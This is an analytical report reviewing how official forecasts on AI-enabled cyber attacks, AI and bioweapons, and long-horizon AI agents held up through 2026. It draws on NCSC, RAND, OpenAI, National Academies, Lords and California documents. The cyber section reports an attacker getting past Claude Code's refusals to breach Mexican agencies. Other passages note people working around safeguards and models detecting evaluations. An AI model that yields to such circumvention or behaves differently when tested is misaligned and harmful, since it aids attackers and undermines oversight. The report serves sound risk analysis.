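In November 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign in which an AI agent, a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, did most of the work, from studying the targets to taking their data. Jiwon Lim reviewed such cases in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026) for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and called this one a significant development. She noted that it was one of the first confirmed cases of its kind and that the attacker was probably a group backed by the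 Chinese state, not an ordinary criminal.

Lim thought a different case was more typical. Between 2025 and 2026, one capable attacker used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies. The attacker directed every stage, but AI let them examine hundreds of servers and work much faster than anyone could alone. Claude Code refused at first, but within 40 minutes the attacker got round its safeguards and began a live attack.

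From such cases, Lim concluded that autonomous attacks "remain largely aspirational". CSIS cites the security company CrowdStrike, which counted 89 per cent more attacks by groups using AI in 2025 than in 2024, but most of these attacks used familiar methods. Malicious software written with AI often contained errors, which less skilled attackers frequently could not spot. The groups that gained most had enough skill to check a model's work but too few people to operate on a large scale. Lim worried that officials who planned for fully automated attacks would neglect passwords, updates and other basic protections.

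This fits the NCSC's predictions better than the test results do. In both assessments, the NCSC expected AI to improve existing methods, and in 2024 it expected the more sophisticated uses to remain limited to skilled and well-funded attackers.

Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September 2026. The attackers were using software that security professionals had designed to test their own defences, often with cheap open models, which anyone can download and run. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

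The NCSC's account of these attacks also supported the sceptics in several ways. The agents exploited no new weaknesses and were easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The agency warned, however, that future tools might be harder to detect. Martin does not report how closely people steered the attacks, so we cannot tell from them whether the attackers needed to be skilled.

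Most successful attacks on British organisations still had little to do with new technology. The NCSC rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including scam emails and the misuse of valid accounts.

### Was the limit wrong?

| Source | What it judged unlikely or ruled out | Period | Verdict in December 2026 |
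|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, October 2023 | AI fully automates computer hacking | By 2025 | Still standing, with no documented case in the period |
| NCSC, January 2024 | Attackers make more advanced use of AI | Before 2025 | Still standing, though "advanced" is vague |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Someone develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | To 2027 | Overtaken only in tests |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Attacks no longer need skilled people in the loop | None given | Overtaken only in tests |

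The verdicts on the 2025 assessment depend on what "advanced" means. If an advanced attack is one with many steps across several machines, AISI has shown that a model can carry one out without human direction. If the attacker must also stay hidden from people trying to stop the attack, AISI has not tested that on its practice networks.

In 2023 the British government identified finding flaws and evading detection as AI's weak points in hacking. AI has since become very good at finding flaws. Whether it can evade detection remains in doubt, since the agents the NCSC saw in the autumn of 2026 were noisy.

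Lim's cases are also weaker evidence than they seem for the sentence about skilled actors. The NCSC wrote that skilled people would *need* to remain in the loop, but the Mexican breach shows only that a skilled person did. An attacker might direct every stage because the model would otherwise fail, or just to choose what to steal.

Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview, the model AISI tested, to about 50 companies, according to The Decoder, so most attackers were working with weaker models. Their record in early 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what they could have done with Mythos Preview.

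### How the NCSC's position has changed

The NCSC's newer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, has been online since November 2026 and looks ahead to 2028. The agency's headline statements from that autumn do not mention the 2025 sentence about skilled actors. They focus on what AI will do, whereas the earlier papers also described limits on it.

In its annual review of 3 November 2026, the agency judged it "highly likely" (80 to 90 per cent on the yardstick) that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028, Constantin reported. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment. This judgement is consistent with the 2025 forecast, because a person could still run such an attack. The review's chapter on AI uses "unlikely" about motives. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI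 on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want and highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

The warnings also began to cover shorter periods. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced AI was likely to increase cyber risk "over the coming months", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026).

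The clearest change came on 1 December, after the Zero Energy results. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh wrote that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those below its basic standards. It added that defenders could probably detect such attacks, and that the tests did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

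According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC also advised that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is now likely to be out of date. By that standard, organisations should no longer rely on its own May 2025 assessment.

The NCSC expects open models to reach a comparable level of hacking ability during 2027. The 2025 forecast runs "to 2027". If that meant the start of the year, the forecast ends in less than a month. If it meant the end of the year, the forecast also covers the months when attackers will probably be able to download such a model and run it without a company's safeguards.

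## What happened to official findings about AI and biological weapons?

On 25 January 2024, the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research organisation that advises policymakers, announced the results of an experiment on AI and biological weapons. OpenAI published a trial on the same subject six days later. Neither found that AI gave would-be attackers a statistically significant advantage, and some readers took this to mean that the risk was low.

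### RAND's red-team exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which researchers played the attackers. Twelve main teams of three each received one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model. RAND used two unnamed models from summer 2023. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

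The plans written without AI averaged 3.52 and those written with AI averaged 3.30. No plan scored 7 or higher, the range RAND called satisfactory. The 0.22-point difference was not statistically significant. Its p-value was 0.64, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 64 per cent of such experiments. Researchers usually require a figure below 5 per cent.

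A p-value like this shows only that the experiment could not distinguish the gap from chance. That can happen because AI makes no difference or because the experiment was too small to detect a difference, and the p-value alone does not show which. People often misread it as a 64 per cent chance that AI makes no difference, or even as proof that it makes none.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of AI is more informative, and runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The 12 teams scored between 1.98 and 5.11. The variance was 0.34 for the four teams without AI and 0.99 for the eight with it, so the standard error of the difference was √(0.34/4 + 0.99/8), or about 0.46 points. The interval extends a little over two standard errors on each side of the estimate.

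RAND's data did not rule out a gain of 0.8 points, which would have improved the average plan by almost a quarter. The true gain would have had to be about 1.4 points, or 40 per cent, for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Halving the width of the confidence interval would have required roughly four times as many teams.

To show that AI gives no meaningful help, researchers have to decide beforehand how much help would matter, then test enough people to rule out a gain of that size. Nobody had agreed on that amount in 2024.

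The exercise also mixed up what the models could do with which questions they would answer. One model refused many detailed questions, and most of the teams using it complained that it was unhelpful and went back to searching the internet. This was weak elicitation, and the result may reflect how well one company's safeguards worked in 2023 more than what the model knew.

RAND noticed the problem and added a team skilled at getting around safeguards. That team's plan scored 5.24, the highest of any plan. But from the chat logs, its members seemed to have done well by reading academic papers carefully, and the plan did not go through the final round of judging, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a team mattered more than access to AI.

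Two other teams had little experience with either biology or language models, so they most resembled the novices who worry many biosecurity experts. Their plans ranked last and third from last out of 15. Both teams had access to AI, and RAND had no similar team without access, so the exercise cannot show whether AI helped them.

### How the wording grew stronger

Mouton and colleagues wrote that planning a biological attack "currently lies beyond" what the models could assist with. They added that they had not measured how far beyond, and recommended larger tests and continued monitoring. RAND's abstract was even more cautious, stating that using the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

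RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), a newsletter item announcing the report, made a much stronger claim than the report's abstract, which describes what RAND measured. The newsletter said that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack" and therefore do not increase the risk of one. A study with 12 teams could not establish that. The newsletter did note that research should continue as the technology evolved. According to DailyAI, Christopher Mouton himself warned that later models might close the gap.

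The best reason for reassurance in RAND's report was the record of past attacks. A database covering 50 years of terrorism lists 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 attacks of all kinds, or about one in 5,800. More than half of the 36 killed nobody. This suggests that such attacks are very hard to carry out, though nearly all of the 36 happened before language models existed.

### OpenAI's trial

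OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. In each group, 25 people chosen at random could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 could use only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks. Graders who did not know which tools each person had used scored the answers out of 10.

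Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than biologists without it. For students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", where "uplift" means improvement over what people can do with the tools they already have.

The biologists and the students used different versions of GPT-4, so comparing their results does not show that AI helps experts more than beginners. OpenAI gave the biologists a special version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version, and OpenAI noticed that they spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. About 10 per cent of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1 per cent of the biologists'.

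None of the gains counted as statistically significant, but this depended on a correction that OpenAI applied. If researchers make many comparisons, a few will look significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. OpenAI used five measures on five tasks in two groups, which makes 50 comparisons. If it corrected for all of them, a result needed a p-value below 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy.

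Gary Marcus, who usually criticises people for overrating language models, objected that OpenAI had understated the danger. He rejected the correction and pointed out that no experiment can prove that an effect is absent. He doubted that anyone would have questioned the result if each condition had included more than 25 people.

Corrections like this one help scientists avoid announcing flukes as discoveries. In a safety test, however, missing a real danger may be much worse than raising a false alarm. OpenAI, which had designed the trial as a possible "tripwire" to signal the need for caution, itself wrote that many modern statistical methods aim mainly to avoid false positives, whereas missed dangers make a tripwire less reliable. It also acknowledged that 100 people were enough to detect only very large effects.

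The phrase "at most" is harder to defend because it suggests an upper limit. A gain of 0.88 points is in the middle of the range that the data allow, so the true gain may have been larger. One summary, *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, left the mild uplift out of its headline and called the additional risk negligible.

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) argued that both organisations had overstated their results. RAND had tested whether people could write a plan, and OpenAI had tested whether they could find information, but neither had tested whether anyone could make a weapon. This gap weakens alarming interpretations of the results as much as reassuring ones. A better score on a written task might not bring anyone closer to an attack, and OpenAI thought that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise was more likely to hold attackers back than a lack of information.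 Walsh also noted that anyone who missed an early step in OpenAI's tasks got no credit for later ones. Two people with very different knowledge could therefore get the same low score.

### The National Academies report

The US Department of Defense sponsored a broader review by a National Academies expert committee, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). It covers specialised AI tools trained on biological data, such as models that predict the shapes of proteins. It excludes general chatbots, so it does not address the questions that RAND and OpenAI had studied.

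The committee judged three possible misuses separately. It found that existing tools could design toxins, though it expected any harm to remain local. It also found that tools for making an existing virus or bacterium more harmful were limited by poor data and very complex biology, and that no available tool could design a virus from scratch.

Assessing the three capabilities separately was good practice, because a single verdict on "AI and biological weapons" would have hidden that the first already existed. The committee also warned that the third would increase risk the most if it ever arrived.

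The National Academies committee also explained its finding on viruses by pointing to a lack of data. To design a dangerous virus, a model would have to learn which genetic sequences produce which traits, and scientists have measured those traits for very few viruses. One database held more than 15 million sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, but researchers had studied the behaviour of only a small fraction of them. The committee expected tools to improve when better data appeared, and described data as the leading indicator of new capabilities.

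In its most useful recommendation, the Academies' report therefore asked the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute to adopt an "if-then" strategy, in which certain events would prompt officials to reassess the risk. One such event was the arrival of a model that could predictably generate a new virus able to copy itself. Readers then knew what kind of result to watch for, which the NCSC's 2024 assessment, with its vague assumption about "transformative" AI, had not made clear.

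### Sixteen working viruses

Official findings about AI and biological weapons had to wait six months. The preprint *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* appeared in September 2025. *Science* published the final paper (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) on 6 August 2026, dropping "novel" from the title to make it *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*.

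Bacteriophages are viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people, animals or plants. The researchers used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models that learn patterns in DNA much as language models learn patterns in text. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), the team generated thousands of candidate genomes, chose nearly 300 and built 285. Of those, 16 (about 6 per cent) produced working viruses.

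Some of the 16 killed bacteria better than the natural virus they were modeled on. A mixture of them also worked against bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus, which might one day help doctors treat infections that antibiotics cannot. King and colleagues found that one of the new viruses packaged its DNA using a protein from a distant branch of the evolutionary tree, so the AI had evidently done more than change a few letters of the natural virus's DNA.

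The senior author was Brian Hie, of Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. He had also written the technical appendix to the Academies' report, so the committee had been in touch with one of the people best placed to disprove its finding. The appendix, *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design* (Hie, 2025), described Evo as a model that could make progress on generating biological sequences "at multiple levels of biological complexity". Hie wrote it alone, and it does not necessarily represent the Academies' views. It does not show that he disagreed with the finding on viruses or expected to disprove it so soon.

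### Was the finding overtaken?

The committee and its press office worded the finding in several ways, so what happened to it depends on which version the reader means.

| Where it appears | What it ruled out | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | AI tools designing a "completely new virus" | Overtaken, if a working variation on a known virus counts as new |
| Summary, read with a definition in chapter 3 | AI tools designing a virus with no existing example to work from | Still standing, because the team used a known virus as a template |
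| Summary | Any known dataset that could train a tool to design viruses | Overtaken for viruses that infect bacteria |
| Formal conclusion of chapter 3 | AI tools designing from scratch an agent that could cause an epidemic or pandemic | Still standing |

The dispute over the first version is about how different a virus must be to count as new. eukaryote thinks the AI only produced variations on something it had been trained to reproduce. In eukaryote's comparison with a famous poem, described earlier, the model was further trained on 15,000 poems, 134 of them copies of the one it then had to write. But eukaryote also wants scientists to stop this kind of work before it goes any further.

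Other scientists give the AI more credit. *From prompts to genomes*, published in October 2026, describes the viruses as having "substantial evolutionary novelty". It also distinguishes between generating a genome from example sequences, as King and colleagues did, and designing one to meet a specification. Someone who wanted a virus with particular properties, and had no close relative to copy, would need the second approach.

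This distinction supports the committee's formal conclusion. The committee was most concerned about viruses that infect people, and a designer would have to predict how easily such a virus spreads and how much harm it does. A bacteriophage that kills bacteria in a dish is weak evidence that AI can make those predictions. The committee had also noted that AI-assisted design took repeated rounds of laboratory testing even for the harmless, well-studied viruses used in gene therapy.

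The committee's statement about data has held up less well. The committee wrote that no datasets suitable for training a virus-designing model were known to exist. But *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics* reports that Evo had been trained on 2.7 million microbial genomes, and describes another model, megaDNA, trained on the genomes of bacteriophages. For simple viruses like these, sequences alone turned out to be enough. The committee meant the much richer data needed for human pathogens but did not specify this in that sentence.

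This also exposes a weakness in the if-then strategy. An official watching for new datasets, as the committee advised, would have had no warning of the bacteriophage work, which relied largely on existing data, but one watching for a model that could generate working viruses would have noticed it at once. Whether a 6 per cent success rate counts as "predictably" is debatable, but at that rate a batch of 50 designs would have about a 94 per cent chance of including at least one that works.

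When the committee wrote that no available tool could design a virus, at least one of the tools later used in the bacteriophage work was already available. Hie described that tool, the first Evo model, in the committee's own appendix, and his team later used it in the work. Evo still needed further training on related viruses before it could design one, and nobody had shown that this would work. The committee could have accurately written in March 2025 that no one had yet shown that a tool could design a virus. Its stronger claim that no available tool could do so was probably already wrong for bacteriophages, though nobody could have known it at the time.

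The work worried people who had no dispute with the committee. Kovac, in *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried*, reported fears of misuse as well as hopes for treating resistant infections. According to Xinhua, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called in a *Science* commentary for laws requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences.

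### Knowledge and laboratory skill

Most people who might want a biological weapon could not use a tool like Evo, let alone build what it designed. The evidence on whether ordinary language models are removing that obstacle changed quickly after the two studies of January 2024.

Part of the change came from a harder test, the Virology Capabilities Test. It asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, which people usually learn to solve by working alongside someone experienced. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took the test.

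That result soon reached policymakers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had asked for expert advice on AI after vetoing a safety bill in September 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written in response, called recent improvements in biology "especially striking" and said that o3 "outperforms 94% of expert virologists". It said the evidence that AI could help novices with biological and similar weapons had grown even since its draft of March 2025. It also cited OpenAI's warning that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to a model because the company could not rule out the danger.

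Their sentence about virologists has the opposite fault to RAND's newsletter. It does not mention that the comparison was a written test, so a reader could easily conclude that o3 is better at virology than 94 per cent of virologists. A virologist also has to grow cells, keep samples clean and notice when something looks wrong. A high score shows that a model can give good advice about these tasks, but not that a beginner could follow it.

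Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons* summarises a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts put the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.3 per cent (one in about 330 years) and expected advances in AI to raise it to 1.5 per cent (one in about 67 years). They thought that safeguards could bring the risk almost back to 0.3 per cent. These are opinions about an event with very few precedents, so the fivefold increase is better read as a sign of the experts' concern than as a measurement.

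RAND meanwhile published a very different conclusion from its earlier one. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) first appeared in June 2025, and RAND released its own edition on 31 December. Brent and McKelvey talked with three 2024 models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on a difficult piece of laboratory work with a virus. They considered the models "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons".

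Many experts believe that making a biological weapon depends on tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Brent and McKelvey also argued that safety assessments rely too heavily on this belief for reassurance. They cited a Norwegian extremist who had carried out complex chemistry to make an explosive, and argued that language models can put into words much of what such a project needs to succeed.

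The two RAND papers have different authors and answer different questions, so their different findings don't mean that RAND changed its mind. Mouton and colleagues compared people with and without AI, using models from 2023 that often refused to help. Brent and McKelvey examined the answers of newer models and had no comparison group. Nobody in their study tried to follow the instructions, so it cannot show how much the models would add to what a determined person could find elsewhere. The two sets of results would be consistent if 2024 models explained laboratory work well but gave most people little practical advantage.

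RAND's titles and summaries obscured this. Someone who saw only the January 2024 newsletter and the title of the 2025 paper would have read first that AI does not increase the risk and then that it does. The first experiment was too small to support such a firm denial, and the second could not measure an increase.

A better test would give beginners harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, let a randomly chosen half use AI, and count how many tasks each group completes. This would capture the tacit knowledge that written tests miss, but it would still have the same statistical problem as RAND's exercise. If only a few beginners in either group finished the work, a trial with 100 or 200 people could easily miss a doubling in the success rate. Officials would need to see the range of effects consistent with the data before treating a null result as reassuring.

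A trial of that kind would also have to take into account which tools current models can operate. The Academies' committee had noted that misusing specialised biological tools took some expertise, and had considered whether AI agents might one day reduce that need. In June 2026, Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND tested how well seven AI agents could choose and run such tools (*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*). The agents could manage the first steps, which the researchers thought might lower the barrier for people without the expertise. The researchers had not yet tested whether an agent could use the tools to design anything, and they recommended further work to find out.

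## How do expert statements become policy conclusions?

RAND's newsletter made a stronger claim than the RAND study it announced. Politicians are usually several steps further from the evidence. A committee hears experts, its staff summarise the testimony, the members agree on conclusions, and many readers see only the executive summary. Readers can check most of these steps for two reports, one from the House of Lords in February 2024 and one from California in June 2025, because the earlier documents are public. Both reports drew on the same supposed limit, that AI systems could not carry out long plans or projects.

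### What the witnesses told the Lords

On 19 September 2023, Baroness Stowell, chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, asked two professors whether large language models posed a limited risk or an existential one, meaning a risk of human extinction. She wanted "a simple answer" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023, question 22).

Phil Blunsom was a computer scientist at Oxford and chief scientist of Cohere, which builds and sells language models. He did not see a strong existential risk from them "that would rise to requiring a national response" on the level of nuclear proliferation or climate change. He added that many experts would disagree about where to place different technologies.

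In paragraph 151 of its report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee quoted the start of Blunsom's sentence and left out the comparison. In the full sentence, Blunsom ranks language models below other dangers that compete for a government's attention. Someone could agree with that ranking and still want a national response, though a smaller one. The shortened version is an unqualified statement that there is no strong risk. The cut removed the standard Blunsom was using to judge the risk, but it did not reverse his view, since he also put language models "in the limited risk space".

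Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, said he "would not completely disagree" with Blunsom about the language models of the time. He thought they were part of what superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would need, but did not lead directly to it. He thought the biggest missing part was long-term planning in the real world.

Answering a follow-up question, Russell explained the difficulty using AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. AlphaGo can plan 60 or 70 moves ahead, but 70 steps would cover less than a tenth of a second for a robot that sends its motors 1,000 commands a second. People cope by planning at several levels. For example, they decide to attend a committee meeting, and only later decide which foot to move first. Russell said researchers did not really know how to make a machine do this.

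In his first answer, Russell had also said that many research groups were working on the missing abilities and "making rapid progress". Some of his colleagues thought there might be "as little as five years" to work out what to do. Russell was more conservative, but said he could not be sure that researchers would need more than 20 years.

Paragraph 152 includes the missing ability and the remark about 20 years but omits the rapid progress and the five years, so 20 is the only number beside Russell's name. He was refusing to promise that there would be that much time, but a hurried reader could take 20 years for his estimate.

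### From testimony to "almost certain"

The committee concluded in paragraph 155 that it was "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within ten. It added that the subject must not distract the government from opportunities and from more limited, immediate risks.

This forecast has not failed so far, since no such catastrophe has happened, but its first period runs until February 2027 and its second until 2034. Three years without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the committee judged the risk correctly, because the chance of that outcome would have been 95 per cent if the true risk over those years was 5 per cent, and 99.9 per cent if it was one in a thousand.

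The evidence supported the three-year forecast fairly well. Blunsom saw no strong existential risk from language models. Russell thought 2023's models lacked abilities they would need, and even the shortest estimate he relayed was five years.

The ten-year forecast had much less support. Five years from Russell's testimony is 2028, well within the decade, and Russell would not rule out any date in the next 20 years. The committee also quoted researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, who had told it that current capabilities were "meaningfully different" from those an existential threat would require. Their statement was about the present, so it is weak evidence about 2034.

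The best support for the committee's forecast came from surveys it cited from a government discussion paper. Some respondents from industry had put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 10 per cent, and others thought it unlikely. If a catastrophe requires human-level AI, and such AI would cause one 10 per cent of the time, the first estimate implies about a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2035. The committee could have defended its forecast this way, but it did not set out the argument, and both assumptions are open to dispute.

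The committee's estimates also contradict each other. It said an existential catastrophe was "highly likely" not to happen within a decade. On the probability yardstick, that phrase means 80 to 90 per cent, which leaves a 10 to 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Yet in paragraph 154 the committee called the overall likelihood a "remote chance", which on the same scale is at most about 5 per cent. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens cannot be smaller than the chance that it happens in the next ten years. The committee surely did not mean to put the risk at one in ten or higher. It probably wanted a phrase slightly weaker than "almost certain" and did not check the number.

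The committee admitted in paragraph 141 that there were no warning indicators for a rapid escalation of AI capabilities leading to catastrophe, and called this an "intelligence blind spot". Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had confirmed the gap and contrasted it with pandemics, whose warning signs scientists understand well. Without such indicators, nobody would have known if the ten-year forecast was starting to go wrong. This is a good reason to hold the forecast less firmly, although the lack of indicators does not make a disaster more likely.

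### Changes within the Lords report

The committee also described "catastrophic" risks, which are smaller than existential ones, differently in its evidence and its conclusions. Paragraph 130 describes a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties "and/or" over £10 billion in damage. The conclusion in paragraph 140 is about thousands of deaths in Britain "and tens of billions in financial damages". A cyber attack that cost £12 billion and killed nobody would count under the first description but not the second, so the change made the forecast easier to get right.

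According to paragraph 131, most of the evidence suggested that catastrophes were "less likely" within three years. In paragraph 140, this became "not likely". "Less likely" is a comparison and fits almost any probability, whereas "not likely" means the probability is below half. But the committee said in both paragraphs that nobody could rule such events out.

The largest change is in the executive summary, where the committee wrote that wider concerns about existential risk "are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". The committee did not use the word "exaggerated" in the seven paragraphs on existential risk. It called the threat "highly disputed", noted that some experts remained concerned, and accepted that the government had a duty to monitor it. The summary also gives no period for the claim, so a minister who read only the summary would not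 have learned that the committee was surest about the next three years.

The committee's recommendations were more careful than that line. The committee asked the AI Safety Institute to publish warning indicators for catastrophic risk "as an immediate priority", and wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models. It thought relying on voluntary promises from a few companies would be naive. But it also wrote that the government's attention had moved too far towards a narrow view of AI safety, and a low estimate of existential risk made that criticism easier to argue.

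Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) is the official record of the House of Lords debate on the report, held on 21 November 2024. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, objected to the committee's hope that concern about existential risk would decline. He was "not happy to rely on hope", and argued that even a very unlikely catastrophe justifies paying for insurance. He too simplified the forecast, describing it as covering three years and leaving out the ten-year part.

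Lord Griffiths, who had sat on the committee, recalled that its specialist adviser, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, had urged members at the outset to focus on the positives and not dwell on the negatives, though Wooldridge had granted that there were some. Griffiths had disagreed at the time. This is one member's memory, but if it is accurate, the committee was advised on its tone before it heard most of its evidence.

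Baroness Stowell told the House that the committee's overall assessment still looked sound. The science minister, Lord Vallance, described some of the disagreement that the summary had left out. He called the existential threat "hotly debated among experts" and contrasted Yann LeCun, who thought the fear ridiculous, with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prizewinner who thought the threat urgent.

### A limit passed on to California

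The *International AI Safety Report*, whose text was completed in early December 2024, said most experts agreed that AI was "currently not capable" of useful household robotics, of consistently avoiding false statements, or of independently carrying out long projects "such as multi-day programming or research projects". A footnote to this list referred readers to Yoshua Bengio's later note about o3. The report also warned that proving the absence of a capability is particularly difficult.

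Bommasani and colleagues repeated the list in section 1.3.1 of the California expert group's final report, published on 17 June 2025. "Most experts agree", they wrote, that "current foundation models" cannot independently carry out long-term projects, "such as multi-day programming or research tasks".

The California report openly built on the international report and copied the limit correctly, but "current" now referred to a different set of models. The international experts were judging the AI of late 2024. The California report's examples of frontier models, dated March 2025, included o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the earlier experts could not have considered. More than six months passed between the end of the evidence and publication, and section 1.3.1 gives no date for the experts' agreement.

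The statement was probably still true in June 2025. That March, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had introduced a measure of this kind of limit, called the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. The best model then had a horizon of about 50 minutes on METR's software tasks.

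A date and a trend would have shown readers how long the limit might last. Two eight-hour days are about 19 times as long as 50 minutes, so the time horizon had to double a little more than four times. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) that it had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically. AI would reach two-day tasks in the late summer of 2027 at the slower rate, or in October 2026 at the faster one. An official who saw this calculation in 2025 would have known that a law based on the limit might be out of date soon after it took effect.

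Such projections are rough. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth in time horizons was less impressive than it looked.

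### What agents could do by late 2026

Progress was nevertheless close to the faster projection or ahead of it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts felt much too conservative. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long tasks left that could distinguish between strong models.

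METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes an Epoch AI benchmark on which AI rebuilds entire programs without seeing their original code.

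Research has proved harder for AI models than programming. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

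OpenAI's own figures support this. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. That is fast progress, but the agents are still a long way from completing research projects that take several days.

The California sentence makes one claim about programming and another about research. The denial about programming is now out of date, but only on the benchmark tasks METR used. The denial about research still stands. The same evidence is also relevant to Russell's testimony, because it shows that AI can now plan and carry out much longer pieces of work than it could in 2023, at least on a computer. This weakens one of the reasons for the Lords' ten-year forecast, though the forecast may still prove correct.

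To its credit, the California report says a page later, in section 1.4, that models had "rapidly improved" since September 2024 and that AI agents could now complete tasks such as booking reservations with little supervision. It calls the evidence on how useful agents were in practice "uneven and immature". It also says that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so tests might understate the harm they could do. A reader of both sections would have known not to rely on the list for long. But a list of limits is easy to copy by itself, as the California report did in the earlier section.

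The California version also made one claim more alarming than its source. The international experts had written that some of them thought AI could cause harm on the scale of whole societies "within the next few years", which the California version changed to "within the next few months". The change may have been a deliberate response to newer evidence, but the California version doesn't explain it, and the passage reads as a summary of the international report.

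Bengio's group soon decided that an annual report was too slow, and in October 2025 it issued the first of its shorter updates, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The update's foreword notes that new training methods let AI work independently for longer. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), followed in February.

### Politicians' statements

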